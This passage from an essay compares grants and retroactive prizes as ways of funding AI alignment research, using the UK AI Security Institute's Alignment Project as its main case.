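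Grant reviewers have to judge plans and people instead of results. The Alignment Project is a large recent example of a grant fund, run by the UK's AI Security Institute with partners that include governments, charities and AI companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications. The fund came to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

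Reviewers first assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Shortlisted applicants then improved their plans and budgets with the institute's help before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the applications again. These criteria are no easier to measure than the quality of a finished essay. The NIH studies found that grant reviewers often disagree, and Wentworth's argument also applies, since a funder who doesn't understand a field will struggle to tell which teams are capable.

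Grants have two advantages for this kind of work, though. The first is that researchers can afford expensive projects. If all 800 teams had carried out a £450,000 project first and the best 60 had received prizes, the teams would have spent £360 million to win £27 million. The second is that funders can change their minds as they learn more. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute's researchers can advise recipients throughout a project, while contest judges usually see an entry once.

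Some of the funded projects could have suited a prize. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and a contest could measure how accurate the predictions are. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are developing a framework for the rules and incentives around AI systems. A panel would have to read the framework to judge it, and its value may depend on how other people use it years later.

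It is too early to say how well the reviewers chose. It would be useful to compare the later work of the 41 shortlisted teams that received nothing with that of the 60 winners. If the unfunded teams' work is as good, the final review added little. In February 2026, the institute planned to open a second round that summer, but it later said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

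### Paying for work that has proved useful

Sponsors can also wait several years and then reward work that turned out to matter, whether or not anyone entered it in a contest. These retroactive prizes suit conceptual research because some of it becomes testable later. Carlsmith mentions early ideas about deceptive AI systems and about using AI to help people supervise AI, which researchers could test only once models became more capable. A panel judging these ideas today can look at experiments that were not available in 2018, when it would have had to rely on argument alone.

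Waiting to award the prize would also have helped with the Claude agents' method, which gave no clear gain on a commercial model. A sponsor could promise to pay only after independent groups have made a method work on larger models.

However, the promise of a distant prize doesn't fund much research. Someone who sees a 5% chance of winning £500,000 in five years, and discounts future money by 10% a year, should value it at about £15,500. That might persuade a salaried researcher to write up an idea, but it wouldn't support a team. Retroactive prizes therefore work better alongside grants than in place of them.

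Even in hindsight, judges may not know whom to reward. Wentworth gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 people who build it do their jobs correctly. If it fails, the person who made one connector may never learn whether that part caused the failure. Similarly, if an AI system behaves well, judges may not know which of a hundred research ideas helped, or whether the system would have behaved well without them. They would then be tempted to reward the most cited work, which may only have been the most popular.

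The delay is also a problem for research meant to prevent a disaster. A retroactive prize can reward an idea that made today's models easier to supervise, because people can observe the improvement. But decisive evidence about whether an idea works for much more capable systems may come only after developers have had to rely on that idea.
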